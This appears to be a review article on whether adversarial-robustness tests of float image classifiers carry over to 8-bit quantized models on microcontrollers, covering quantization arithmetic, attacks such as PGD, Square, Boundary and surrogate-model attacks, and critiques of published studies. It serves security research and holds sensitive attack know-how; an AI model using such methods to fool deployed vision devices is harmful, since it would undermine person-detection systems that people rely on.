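# Adversarial robustness of quantized neural networks on microcontrollers: do tests made on full-precision models carry over?

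## Why models on microcontrollers are quantized, and how robustness is tested

A microcontroller is a small computer on a single chip, with a processor, working memory, permanent storage and pins that connect it to a sensor or a switch. These chips are cheap and use very little power, and billions of them are in doorbells, wearables and factory equipment. Running neural networks on them is called TinyML. A typical task is deciding whether a camera picture contains a person, so that a doorbell activates only for visitors.

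Engineers train these networks on ordinary computers, using 32-bit floating-point numbers. This version is called the float model. Before putting the network on the chip, they convert its numbers to small integers, usually 8 bits wide. This conversion is called quantization, and it produces the integer model.

A small, carefully computed change to an image can often make a neural network give the wrong answer, even though a person would notice little or no difference. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to keep giving the right answer under such changes. Researchers developed most of the attacks that measure it on float models running on workstations. The doorbell runs the integer model, which can give slightly different outputs for the same image. How far results from the float model hold for the integer model depends on how the conversion alters the numbers and how each attack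 finds its changes to the image.

### What fits on the chip

Two kinds of memory limit what a microcontroller can run. Flash keeps its contents without power and stores the program and the network's weights. RAM is working memory, which holds the picture and the intermediate results (the activations) while the network runs. *Bringing ExecuTorch to Arm Cortex-M CPUs* (2026), a post by engineers at Meta and Arm, gives the usual figures as under 1 MB of RAM, a few megabytes of flash and a power budget in milliwatts. In *TinyML Security*, Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) list three typical boards with between 340 KB and 1 MB of RAM and 1 or 2 MB of flash, compared with 8 GB of memory in a phone. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, a study of ten attacks on TinyML models, note that these chips lack the memory-management hardware that Unix-like operating systems need. The chips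 therefore can't swap data to disk when RAM runs out.

Microcontrollers are also limited in the arithmetic they can do quickly. Arm's cheaper Cortex-M cores, such as the M0+ and the M3, have no floating-point unit, so each floating-point multiplication takes a software routine of many instructions. Chip makers can leave the unit out of the M4 and M7 too. Arm's Ethos-U accelerators for microcontrollers compute only with integers. Where a core has vector instructions, it can process more numbers at once if they are narrower, because a 128-bit register holds sixteen 8-bit integers but only four 32-bit floats.

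*Edge Impulse* (2022), a paper on the development platform of that name, reports timings for a small speech model on several boards. On a Raspberry Pi Pico, whose M0+ core has no floating-point unit, one run took 5.7 seconds in floating point and 1.1 seconds in 8-bit integers. On an Arduino Nano 33 BLE Sense, it took 2.9 seconds in floating point and 0.3 seconds in 8-bit integers. The Arduino had the larger proportional speedup even though its M4 core has a floating-point unit, so the lack of one cannot fully explain why integers are faster. Optimized integer routines for the M4 probably account for much of the rest.

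The float model for person detection did not fit on those two boards, which have 256 and 264 KB of RAM. It needed 398 KB of RAM and 904 KB of flash, while the integer version needed 125 KB and 361 KB. Conversion lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 79.9%. Energy use is another reason to quantize. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) note in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* that energy use grows with memory access, which grows with model size.

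The standard person detector makes the sums concrete. It is a MobileNetV1, one of a family of image classifiers that Google designed for phones, at width 0.25, meaning that each layer has a quarter of the original number of channels. The network starts with one ordinary convolution. Thirteen blocks follow, each of which applies a 3×3 filter to every channel separately and then mixes the channels with a 1×1 convolution. A final layer turns 256 numbers into two scores, "person" and "no person". Counting weights from the layer shapes gives:

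| Part of the network | Weights | At 32 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution (3×3, 3 to 8 channels) | 216 | 0.9 KB | 0.2 KB |
| Per-channel 3×3 filters, 13 blocks | 11,160 | 44.6 KB | 11.2 KB |
| 1×1 convolutions, 13 blocks | 196,224 | 784.9 KB | 196.2 KB |
| Final layer (256 to 2) | 512 | 2.0 KB | 0.5 KB |
| Total | 208,112 | 832.4 KB | 208.1 KB |

The actual 8-bit file is larger because it also holds the bias terms, the conversion constants for each layer and a description of the network. *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (Banbury, Reddi and colleagues, 2021) gives its size as 325 KB.

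RAM is even tighter. Memory use peaks in the first block, when the chip must hold a 48×48 map with 8 channels while writing one with 16. Together, the maps contain 55,296 numbers, which take up 221 KB in floating point or 55 KB as 8-bit integers. On a board with 256 KB of RAM, the float version would leave almost nothing for the camera buffer and the rest of the program. It would fit on a board with 640 KB of RAM and 2 MB of flash, so quantization isn't strictly necessary on the better boards. The reasons to quantize there are speed, battery life and the option of using a cheaper chip.

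### One number's way through the integer model

Quantization maps real numbers to evenly spaced values. Each layer's inputs and outputs have a scale S, the distance between neighbouring values, and a zero point Z, the integer that stands for the real number 0. The relation is

real value = S × (q − Z)

where q is the integer in memory. In the other direction, the converter divides the real number by S, rounds, adds Z and clips the result to the range of a signed 8-bit integer, −128 to 127.

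For example, pixel values between 0 and 1 can be quantized with a scale of S = 1/255 and a zero point of Z = −128. An input of 0.7134 is scaled to 0.7134 × 255 = 181.9, which rounds to 182, and adding −128 gives q = 54. If the weights have a scale of 0.01 and a zero point of 0, a weight of −0.428 becomes −43. To multiply the input by this weight, the chip first subtracts the input's zero point, which gives (54 + 128) × (−43) = −7,826.

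A layer adds up many such products in a 32-bit accumulator, so the operation is called multiply-accumulate. In this example, a second product, from an input of 0.502 (128 above the zero point) and a weight of 0.911 (rounded to 91), adds 11,648. A bias of 0.05, which is the integer 1,275 at the combined scale of 0.01/255, is also added. Together with the first product, these bring the accumulator to 5,097.

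That number is on the wrong scale for the next layer. If the layer's outputs run from 0 to 6, their scale is 6/255, again with a zero point of −128. The accumulator must then be multiplied by (0.01/255) ÷ (6/255) = 1/600. The chip does this without floating-point arithmetic by multiplying the accumulator by a precomputed 32-bit integer (here 1,832,519,380) and shifting the product 40 bits to the right. The exact quotient is 8.495, which rounds to 8, so the next layer receives 8 − 128 = −120, which represents the real number 0.188.

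The float model would have computed 0.202, which rounds to 9 on the output grid rather than 8. Three small rounding errors earlier in the calculation moved the result by a whole step, and the next layer takes the shifted value as its input. Changing the first input from 0.7134 to 0.7140, however, has no effect on the integer model, because both values round to 182. The model's output therefore changes in steps as the input varies, which matters for attacks.

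The input values an integer model can take are separated by a fixed grid step, often 1/255 of the pixel range. Pixels from an 8-bit camera already lie on this grid, so they lose nothing when the input is quantized. An attack computed on the float model isn't restricted to the grid and can produce a value such as 0.7140, which lies between two grid values.

Engineers can quantize a network after training or account for rounding during training. In post-training quantization, the converter runs sample pictures through the finished float model, records the range of values at each layer, chooses S and Z to cover that range and rounds the weights. Quantization-aware training includes the rounding in the training process, so that the weights settle at values where rounding does little harm. Training needs derivatives, but the derivative of a rounding function is zero between jumps and undefined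 at them. Engineers usually solve this with the straight-through estimator, which rounds on the forward pass and ignores the rounding when computing derivatives. Simulated quantization uses a floating-point program to imitate the integer model's rounding. Combined with the straight-through estimator, it can provide approximate gradients for attacks as well as for training.

Studies of robustness differ in whether they quantize models during or after training. Costa and Pinto quantized all their models after training, to 8 and 16 bits. Bernhard and colleagues quantized during training and went down to a single bit for some networks. Comparisons of their results should take into account that a one-bit network represents values much more coarsely than the networks usually run on devices such as doorbells.

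On the chip, a small program called a runtime loads and runs the converted network. The usual one is TensorFlow Lite Micro, which David, Duke and colleagues introduced in *TensorFlow Lite Micro* (2021). It is an interpreter, meaning that it reads the network file and calls a prepared routine for each operation. On Arm chips, those routines can come from Arm's own library, CMSIS-NN. Google has since renamed the runtime LiteRT for Microcontrollers, but the software package in Arm's *tensorflow-lite-micro* listing and the robustness studies keep the old name. Since October 2026, people who train in PyTorch have had a second option, ExecuTorch, which also converts networks to 8-bit integers and calls CMSIS-NN. Its developers say it removes chores such as debugging "numerical mismatches" between frameworks.

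### The person-detection task and its benchmark

Each picture in the Visual Wake Words dataset is labelled by whether it contains a person. Google Research introduced the dataset in 2019 by relabelling COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, according to *Designing Object Detection Models for TinyML* (2025). *Wake Vision* (2024) offers a far larger alternative but still describes Visual Wake Words as the de facto standard for TinyML vision.

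Papers use different versions of the Visual Wake Words dataset. The original rule labels a picture "person" if someone fills at least 0.5% of it. *MicroNets* (2020) follows that rule, with 82,783 training and 40,504 test images at 224×224 pixels. *RNNPool* (2020) uses 115,000 training and 8,000 validation images. Banbury and colleagues set the threshold at 2.5% and shrink the pictures to 96×96. Costa and Pinto report 98,568 training and 10,961 test images, which add up to 109,529 rather than the 115,000 they give as the total.

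These differences are a nuisance when comparing ordinary accuracy, and they could matter more for robustness. In a 96×96 image, 0.5% of the area is about 46 pixels, or a patch of roughly 7×7 pixels, while 2.5% is a patch of roughly 15×15. A person 7 pixels tall is presumably much easier to hide with a small change to the image, so two robustness figures for "Visual Wake Words" need not describe the same task.

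The version with 96×96 pixels and two classes is part of MLPerf Tiny, the industry's benchmark for machine learning on very small devices. Banbury and colleagues, from more than 50 organizations, published it in 2021 with four tasks: person detection, keyword spotting, image classification and the detection of abnormal machine sounds. Companies submit results in two divisions. In the closed division, everyone uses the same network and may quantize it after training with supplied calibration data, but may not retrain it. The open division allows retraining, which one team used in the first round for quantization-aware training at 6 and 8 bits.

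MLCommons, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, now lists five tasks, having added wake-word detection in a continuous audio stream. Its *Benchmark Suite Results* page lists version 1.3 as the latest for all five, and its *MLPerf Tiny* page gives September 17, 2025 as the publication date of results. The benchmark measures accuracy, latency and, optionally, energy, but not robustness to adversarial inputs.

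The reference person detector classifies about 86% of the test pictures correctly, but a closed submission needs only 80%. Banbury and colleagues set the lower threshold to allow for quantization and for rounding differences between platforms. Two chips can therefore run versions of the same network, both pass, and disagree about individual pictures. Submitters don't have to find out which pictures these are, or how close the others are to being classified differently. Security has received little attention in TinyML generally. Huckelberry and colleagues counted around 347 publications on TinyML models, hardware and software between 2015 and 2023, and nine on its security.

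### Adversarial examples, norms and budgets

A model assigns each input x to a class f(x). An adversarial example is an altered input x′ that is close to a correctly classified input x but that the model assigns to a different class, so f(x′) ≠ f(x). An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong class, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. When the only classes are "person" and "no person", the two kinds of attack are the same.

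A norm of the difference x′ − x measures how close x′ is to x. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attack may make, measured in the stated norm.

The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it. A 96×96 colour picture has 27,648 values. Changing each value by one grid step gives an L∞ distance of 1/255, or about 0.004, but an L2 distance of √27,648 / 255, or about 0.65. A budget therefore has to be stated with its norm. An L2 budget of 0.65, spread evenly over the picture, allows a change of only about one grid step per value.

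Robust accuracy, which some papers call adversarial accuracy, is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Any measured value is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because the attack can miss adversarial examples that exist within the budget. When it misses them because the model's gradients aren't useful, researchers call this gradient masking, which is an obvious concern with quantized models.

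Attacks also differ in when they stop. A fixed-budget attack makes the model's error as large as it can within ε. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, so it stops at the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the answer switches. It yields a distance for each picture, and the share of pictures whose distance exceeds ε gives a robust accuracy that can be compared with the fixed-budget result. However, the pictures altered by a minimum-norm attack lie barely across the boundary, while those altered by a fixed-budget attack often lie well beyond it.

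### The attacks

The best-informed attacker has the model's weights. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and the attacker can use the weights to compute its gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a quick, crude attack that takes a single step. It computes x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient), which moves every value up or down by the full budget ε, and then clips the result to the legal pixel range. The basic iterative method takes many smaller such steps and brings the result back within the budget after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially the basic iterative method with a random starting point, and is the usual standard for fixed-budget tests.

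AutoAttack is a package of four attacks that needs almost no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one is a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and one is the Square attack, described below. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. One of the PGD versions doesn't work unmodified for person detection, because its loss divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and a two-class model has no third score. Anyone who reports AutoAttack results on Visual Wake Words has therefore had to change or drop that attack.

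DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack that approximates the decision boundary as flat. If g(x) is the correct class's score minus its rival's, the displacement from x to the nearest point on a flat boundary is −g(x) × ∇g / ‖∇g‖², where ∇g is the gradient of g. DeepFool moves the input by this displacement, recomputes g and ∇g, and repeats until the label changes.

The Carlini-Wagner attack treats the search for an adversarial example as an optimization problem. Its L2 form minimizes the size of the change to the input plus a constant c times the penalty max(correct class's score − best rival's score, −κ). A binary search finds a suitable c. With κ = 0, the setting that Bernhard and colleagues used, the penalty stops falling once the label flips, so the attack ends right at the decision boundary. A larger κ pushes the example further past the boundary but requires a larger change.

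An attacker without the weights may still see the model's scores. ZOO (zeroth-order optimization) runs the Carlini-Wagner search but estimates each gradient component from two queries, one with the pixel value slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered. A full gradient for a 96×96 colour picture would take 55,296 queries, so in practice ZOO works on a few pixel values at a time. SPSA, which Bernhard and colleagues also used, is a similar method that uses a fixed number of queries. It shifts all the values at once in random directions and estimates the slope from the resulting difference.

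Square neither uses nor estimates gradients. It places square patches of colour at random positions, each changing the pixels as much as the budget allows, and keeps a patch if it lowers the correct class's score relative to the others. Because the search is random, bad gradients cannot misdirect it, which is a large part of its value in testing.

Finally, the attacker may see only the model's output label. Two attacks for this case look for the smallest change to a picture that makes the model misclassify it. The Boundary attack starts with a picture that the model already gets wrong, such as pure noise, and moves it towards the original in small random steps, rejecting any step that makes the model's answer right again. GeoDA (geometric decision-based attack) finds a point on the decision boundary, where the model's label changes. It then estimates the boundary's orientation from the labels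 of nearby points and uses this to find a boundary point closer to the original.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Type |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Weights | Fixed-budget |
| PGD | Weights | Fixed-budget |
| AutoAttack | Weights (scores suffice for its Square part) | Fixed-budget test, with one minimum-norm part |
| DeepFool | Weights | Minimum-norm |
| Carlini-Wagner | Weights | Minimum-norm |
| ZOO | Scores | Minimum-norm |
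| Square | Scores | Fixed-budget |
| Boundary | Labels only | Minimum-norm |
| GeoDA | Labels only | Minimum-norm |

Costa and Pinto use the common names white-box, gray-box and black-box for the three levels of access. In their gray-box case, the scales and zero points are also secret. These categories don't establish what an attacker could extract from a real device such as a doorbell.

### Three questions inside the word "transfer"

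A direct attack is computed on the same model it is tested on, while a transferred attack is computed on one model and tested on another. A transferred attack can be computed on the float version of the target or on a surrogate model, which the attacker trains to imitate the target's outputs. When people ask whether robustness results "transfer" from the float model to the integer model, they may be asking whether the same altered images fool the integer model, whether its robustness score is about the same, or whether the attack method still works when run on it.

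For example, if an attack on the float model succeeds on 60 of 100 pictures that both models classify correctly, the float model's robust accuracy on those pictures is 40%.

Feeding the same 60 altered pictures to the integer model tests whether individual adversarial inputs carry over. Suppose only 20 of them fool it, and it also gets the other 40 of the 100 pictures right. The integer model then scores 80% under this transferred attack, which looks like a big improvement.

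The 80% doesn't show whether the measured robust accuracy carries over, because nobody has yet searched for adversarial examples against the integer model itself, whose decision boundary is slightly different. A thorough search within the same budget might find an adversarial example for 58 of the 100 pictures, most of them different from the ones that worked on the float model. The integer model's robust accuracy would then be 42%, close enough to the float model's 40% that the float test was a good guide, even though two thirds of its adversarial inputs did not fool the integer model.

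The original gradient attack may find only five of those 58 when run directly on the integer model, because the model's output changes in steps and the gradient is zero on each flat step. The reported robustness would then be 95%, a result of the attack's limits more than the model's robustness.

Bernhard and colleagues report that adversarial examples transfer very poorly between full-precision and quantized networks, yet the same paper concludes that quantization gives no robust protection. These findings would nearly contradict each other without the distinction between meanings of "transfer". Costa and Pinto ran their white-box attacks only on the float models, then tested the resulting adversarial examples on the integer models. They considered converting the integer model back to floating point, attacking that and rounding the result, but decided that this would also be a test of transferability.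 All their direct attacks on integer models therefore need only scores or labels.

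## The case that integer models are harder to attack

The main evidence that quantization adds robustness comes from Costa and Pinto's direct attacks. Under most of these attacks, the 8-bit model either kept far more of its accuracy than the float model or failed only after much larger changes to the picture. If this difference comes from the models themselves, a manufacturer could test the float model on a workstation and expect the 8-bit model in the doorbell to be at least as robust.

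### The experiment

Costa and Pinto worked with three small image classifiers: ResNet-8, which is the MLPerf Tiny network for CIFAR-10 (60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes); a person detector trained on Visual Wake Words; and a network that recognizes diseases of coffee plants. They converted the models to 16 and 8 bits following TensorFlow Lite Micro's rules. Two researchers ran the experiments independently on two identical STMicroelectronics NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q boards. Conversion hardly changed ordinary accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 was 88.3% for the float model, 88.2% at 16 bits and 87.5% at 8 bits.

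Six of their ten attacks need the weights, so only ZOO, Square, Boundary and GeoDA could be run directly against all three versions. Square ran in two forms, one with an L2 budget and one with an L∞ budget. The table gives the robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the average L2 size of the changes to the images in brackets.

| Attack | Float model | 16-bit model | 8-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7% (0.31) | 72.0% (0.14) | 87.5% (0.00) |
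| Square, L2 | 47.3% (0.87) | 46.6% (0.83) | 67.8% (0.75) |
| Square, L∞ | 6.1% (0.65) | 16.4% (0.54) | 82.3% (0.36) |
| Boundary | 7.7% (0.19) | 8.0% (0.21) | 6.5% (1.38) |
| GeoDA | 11.0% (0.77) | 22.0% (1.72) | 13.0% (2.08) |

The gap is widest for the L∞ form of Square, which may change each pixel value by up to 0.015, a little under four grid steps. It cut the float model's accuracy to below the 10% expected from random guessing, while the 8-bit model lost only about five points.

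The Boundary attack also supports this view. It fooled both models on nearly every picture, but the average L2 change was 0.19 on the float model and 1.38 on the 8-bit model, about seven times as much. For the coffee network, the averages were 7.15 and 25.56, respectively. A broken attack is a less likely explanation here, because the attack succeeded. Misleading gradients can't explain the Square or Boundary results, because neither attack uses gradients.

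Shrestha and Großmann (2024) support Costa and Pinto's finding in *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks*. They tried five attacks, including FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and Boundary, on image classifiers with weights and activations quantized to the same bit width. Some attacks still had a high success rate, but they needed larger changes to the images on the quantized networks, which would make the altered images easier to detect.

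### Why lower precision might move the boundary away

Costa and Pinto treat the size of the change a minimum-norm attack makes to a picture as the picture's distance from the decision boundary. They reason that if such an attack keeps succeeding but requires larger changes as precision falls, the average picture must lie farther from the boundary in a low-precision model. This would also explain the fixed-budget results, since a budget large enough to reach the float model's boundary could be too small to reach a more distant one.

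For a theoretical reason, they turn to Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*. That paper treats the input space as a cube with n dimensions, one for each input value, which the decision boundaries cut into simplices. A simplex is the n-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. If it has volume V and surface area A, the largest sphere that fits inside it has radius

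h = n × V/A

Lines from the sphere's centre to the corners divide the simplex into n + 1 smaller ones, each with height h and one face of the original as its base. Any point inside a smaller simplex is closer to that base than to any other face of the original. If the pictures are spread evenly, their average distance from the nearest face is h/(n + 1), which is close to V/A when n is large.

The number of bits determines how big the simplices are. Coarse weights limit how finely a network can divide the cube, and Gorsline and colleagues use an earlier result by Draghici to put the longest edge of a simplex at no more than √n × 2^(−q) for weights with q bits. They then assume that every region is a regular simplex with edges of exactly this length. Working out V/A for that shape gives

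average distance ≈ 1 / (2^(q + ½) × n^(3/2))

By this formula, removing one bit from the weights doubles the average distance to the boundary.

Their experiments partly agree. They trained networks with 100 hidden neurons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, rounding the weights to between 1 and 10 bits during training, and attacked them with FGSM. Networks with fewer bits were generally more accurate under attack, and those with one-bit weights did best. Under very weak attacks, however, extra precision improved accuracy because it let the network draw tighter boundaries between similar digits. The two effects cancelled out when the attack could change each pixel by about 0.01.

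FGSM is poorly suited to this purpose, as the paper's second test shows. In that test, networks had to tell apart two interleaved spirals of points. As the attack budget grew, accuracy fell to nearly zero and then rose again, because the single large step carried points through the other spiral's region and back into their own. An attack with smaller steps could have stopped in the other spiral's region. Gorsline and colleagues mention gradient masking as a possible reason some of their networks looked so robust.

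The formula also describes an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network poorly. With q = 8 and n = 3,072, it gives an average distance of 0.000000016, tens of millions of times smaller than the 1.38 found with the Boundary attack. Gorsline and colleagues present their model as a worst case, in which the network uses all its precision to divide up the input space, and their measured accuracies on MNIST were generally well above the bound. They also saw little change beyond 10 bits, although the formula predicts that the distance shrinks 64-fold between 10 and 16 bits.

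A more basic difficulty is that their networks learned with coarse weights, whereas Costa and Pinto rounded networks already trained at full precision. Rounding each weight to the nearest 8-bit value will shift the boundaries a little, but there is no obvious reason why they should move away from the pictures more often than towards them. The geometric argument may well apply to networks trained with one or two bits, but for post-training quantization to 8 bits, the case depends on the attack results.

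### Attacks tuned to the float model

Costa and Pinto tuned their attacks aiming to bring the float model's accuracy below chance, then ran them on the integer models with the same settings. They had considered reducing every version's accuracy to 0% and comparing the changes this took, but decided against the extra engineering work of using separate settings for each bit width. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) repeats their conclusion that 8-bit networks resist some attacks better, but objects that Costa and Pinto applied existing attacks without adapting them to the hardware.

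A fair comparison needs the same budget for both models, but not the same number of iterations or step sizes, since settings that suit a smoothly varying model may work poorly on a stepped one. Reusing the float model's settings also biases the comparison in the integer model's favor, because only the float model faces an attack tuned to it. The attacks were not fully tuned even to the float model, as ZOO, GeoDA and the L2 form of Square all left its accuracy above 10% on CIFAR-10.

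Of the attacks on the 8-bit model, ZOO failed most clearly. The 87.5% in the table is the model's ordinary accuracy, and the average change is 0.00, so the attack returned the original images. This can happen because ZOO estimates gradients by slightly raising and lowering pixel values and comparing the model's scores. If it changes a pixel value by only 0.0001, both versions round back to the original value, the scores are identical, and the estimated slope is zero. If the same happens at every pixel, the attack has no direction in which to move. The 16-bit model's grid is more than a hundred times finer, so a change of 0.0001 still registers, and ZOO lowered that model's accuracy to 72.0%.

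Square should be less vulnerable to rounding at the input, because its patches change pixel values by nearly four grid steps. Rounding at the output may hinder it instead. TensorFlow Lite stores an 8-bit model's class probabilities in steps of 1/256. When the model is very confident, a patch can slightly reduce that confidence without changing the stored probability, and Square discards any patch that produces no measurable improvement. Costa and Pinto's figures fit this explanation. On the 8-bit model, the final images differed from the originals in 1,126 of 3,072 values on average, compared with 3,046 on the float model.

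### Whether the Boundary attack measured a distance

The Boundary attack did fool the 8-bit model, but the adversarial picture it found at distance 1.38 sets only an upper limit on the distance to the decision boundary. A better search might find one much closer. The error could be large, because even on the float model the estimate depended heavily on the attack. DeepFool needed an average L2 change of 0.08, Boundary 0.19 and GeoDA 0.77. That almost tenfold range is wider than the sevenfold difference between the float and 8-bit models under Boundary.

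GeoDA's result at 16 bits is another reason for caution. The average change it made to the input was more than twice as large for the 16-bit model as for the float model, even though the two models have almost the same ordinary accuracy and the Boundary attack found nearly the same distance for both. The increase seems more likely to come from a problem with GeoDA's search than from such a large shift in the model's decision boundary.

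Rounding could make the Boundary attack fail on the 8-bit model as the attack's steps get smaller. The attack typically starts from a noise image at an L2 distance of around 20 from the original. Each sideways step is a fraction of the remaining distance, and Costa and Pinto started that fraction at 0.10. At a distance of 1.38, such a step changes each of the 3,072 values by about 0.6 of a grid step. At 0.19, where the search on the float model ended, the change would be 0.09 of a grid step, and rounding would erase nearly all of it.

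The attack's rule for adjusting its step length may not help. As Shrestha and Großmann describe it, the program shortens the sideways steps when fewer than 20% of the trial pictures are still misclassified and lengthens them when more than 50% are. A trial picture that rounds back to the previous one is still misclassified, so it counts as a success even though it gives no new information about the boundary. This does less harm if the program keeps an unrounded copy of the picture between iterations, because small moves can then add up until they cross a rounding threshold. If it keeps only the rounded picture, those moves are lost.

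Whatever the exact cause, 1.38 is far too high as an estimate of the L2 distance to the nearest adversarial example for most pictures. Costa and Pinto used AutoAttack on the float model, with a budget of about one grid step per value, and the resulting pictures cut the 8-bit model's accuracy to 9.8%. One grid step in all 3,072 values is an L2 change of 0.22. More than three quarters of the test pictures therefore have an adversarial example for the 8-bit model within 0.22 of the original, and the Boundary attack missed most of these. The 9.8% result also means that 82.3% can't be the model's true robust accuracy under Square's L∞ budget, because that budget is almost four times as large as AutoAttack's.

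Costa and Pinto also argue for greater distance because pictures that DeepFool computes on the float model fool the integer models less often than they fool the float model. But DeepFool stops almost exactly on the float model's boundary, so a slight shift of that boundary can put many of these pictures back on the correct side, even if the average distance stays the same.

### Distances measured without an attack search

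A small increase in distance could still be real. In *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, Kiselev (2026) estimated the distance directly by dividing the gap between two class scores by the length of the gap's gradient. This gives the length of DeepFool's first step, and Kiselev did no search afterwards. He quantized the weights of a very small digit-recognition network after training but left the activations in floating point, so the gradients stayed usable.

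The table gives the 10th percentile of the distances, meaning that a tenth of the test pictures were closer to the boundary than this.

| Weights | 10th-percentile distance | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Float | 0.1808 | 97.6% |
| 8-bit | 0.1797 | 97.6% |
| 4-bit | 0.1853 | 97.3% |
| 3-bit | 0.1305 | 96.4% |
| 2-bit | 0.0450 | 87.8% |

The distance to the boundary hardly changes as precision falls to 4 bits, then drops sharply. At 8 bits, the boundary itself moved by a median of only 0.0020. These results are evidence against the idea that coarser weights alone increase the distance after training. They don't cover the rounding of activations, which Costa and Pinto's models also had, and the network is much simpler than ResNet-8.

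Duncan and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, examined how well formal robustness guarantees survive quantization. The guarantees come from an SMT solver, a program that can prove that no change within a given range alters a network's answer, so they don't depend on how well an attack searches. They found the quantized networks 98.6% to 99.7% robust relative to the full-precision ones and concluded that quantization causes a negligible loss of robustness. Because the test starts from guarantees for the full-precision model, it is better at revealing losses than gains and can't exclude a modest benefit from quantization.

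Standard attacks, run with settings chosen for float models, often do less damage to 8-bit models or need more visible changes to succeed. This gives some protection against an attacker who runs a downloaded tool directly on the integer model without adjusting it. A larger distance to the decision boundary would protect against better attackers too, but the claim that integer models have one does not hold up for 8-bit models quantized after training. A manufacturer therefore has no good reason to assume that the doorbell is more robust than its float model.

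## The case that the measured robustness is a failure of the attacks

The attacks that left Costa and Pinto's 8-bit models almost unharmed may have searched badly. In *Breaking TinyML* (IEEE Micro, 2026), Jacob Huckelberry, Andrea Mattia Garavagno and colleagues argue that attacks developed for floating-point models suit integer models poorly and so create "an artificial impression of enhanced security". Huckelberry seems to have changed position since co-writing the 2024 survey *TinyML Security*, which reported the greater robustness of 8-bit models without objection and called Costa and Pinto's study perhaps the most important paper on the topic.

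If the newer view is right, the manufacturer may learn less from a high robustness score measured on the doorbell's integer model than from a low score measured on its float model. A better attack should narrow the gap between the two scores.

### Attacking a copy of the model

The attacker in this study can send pictures to the target but sees only the label that comes back. The attacker first built a surrogate by sending the target 50,000 pictures from the training set and recording its answers, then training a large network to reproduce them. That network had already been trained on ordinary photographs, and it was trained for ten more passes on the target's answers. This method is known as Copycat CNN. The surrogate uses floating-point numbers, so the attacker can compute its gradients exactly, which rounding prevents on the integer model.

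The team then ran FGSM and PGD on the surrogate for 1,000 test images, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, or eight grid steps, and tested the altered images on the target. The attack needs queries only to build the surrogate, so altering more images afterwards requires no further queries.

The main targets were an 8-bit and a float version of the MLPerf Tiny network for CIFAR-10. The team tried two surrogates, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV1, both many times larger than the target. The surrogates' predictions matched the target's on 82.7% to 83.8% of inputs, with almost no difference between the 8-bit and float versions. The table gives the accuracy of each version under attack.

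| Attack computed on the surrogate | 8-bit model | Float model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 84.8% |
| FGSM | 50.0% | 51.1% |
| PGD | 38.0% | 40.2% |

The 8-bit model did slightly worse than the float model under both attacks, but the differences are too small to mean much. With 1,000 pictures, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 2.2 points. The attack was much weaker on person detection, where it lowered the 8-bit model's accuracy by at most 12.7 points.

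The team argue that a surrogate can be useful without copying the target perfectly, as long as its decision boundaries have roughly the same shape. That is reasonable, but it is unclear how much the 50,000 queries contributed. CIFAR-10 has exactly 50,000 training pictures, and the target was trained on them, so most of its answers probably matched the public labels. A surrogate trained on those labels without any queries might have worked nearly as well, but the study has no such control. An attacker who targets a commercial doorbell would also be unlikely to have the manufacturer's training pictures.

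### The cost in queries

Microcontrollers run neural networks slowly, so an attack that needs many queries can take days. The team measured the average time per query on three STMicroelectronics boards and multiplied it by the number of queries each attack needs. For Square, they used Costa and Pinto's settings, which allow 1,000 queries per image in the L∞ version and 2,000 in the L2 version. The table shows the estimated attack times for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

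| Attack | Queries | Fastest board | Slowest board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 50,000 | 0.5 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Square, L∞ | 1,000,000 | 9.3 hours | 67.8 hours |
| Square, L2 | 2,000,000 | 18.5 hours | 135.6 hours |

On the slowest board, each query takes about a quarter of a second. The fastest board's camera limits it to 30 pictures a second.

The surrogate saves more time the more pictures the attacker alters, because it can be reused. For fewer than 50 pictures, the L∞ form of Square needs fewer queries than the surrogate. The estimates for Square are also upper limits, because Square stops on each picture as soon as it succeeds. The surrogate's times exclude training, though that happens on the attacker's own computer. However many pictures are altered, the surrogate attack has the advantage of needing only labels, whereas Square needs the model's scores, which the team say real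 TinyML devices rarely reveal.

### Whether the weakness is specific to quantized hardware

*Breaking TinyML* also makes the stronger claim that the attack works by exploiting weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. The argument depends on a comparison with ZOO and Square. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | 8-bit model | Float model |
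|---|---|---|
| PGD on the surrogate | 47.3 | 44.6 |
| FGSM on the surrogate | 35.3 | 33.7 |
| Square, L2 | 19.7 | 41.0 |
| Square, L∞ | 5.2 | 82.2 |
| ZOO | 0.0 | 63.6 |

PGD on the surrogate does far more damage to the 8-bit model than ZOO or either form of Square, but on the float model, ZOO and the L∞ form of Square do more damage than PGD. The team conclude that their attack is specific to quantized models.

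However, the surrogate attack does about the same damage to both models. Its rank changes because ZOO and Square do much worse on the integer model. The comparison therefore supports the team's first claim, that these older attacks are a poor test of integer models, but it doesn't show that the surrogate attack exploits anything peculiar to them. The team also notes that the altered pictures transfer equally well to both versions of the CIFAR-10 network.

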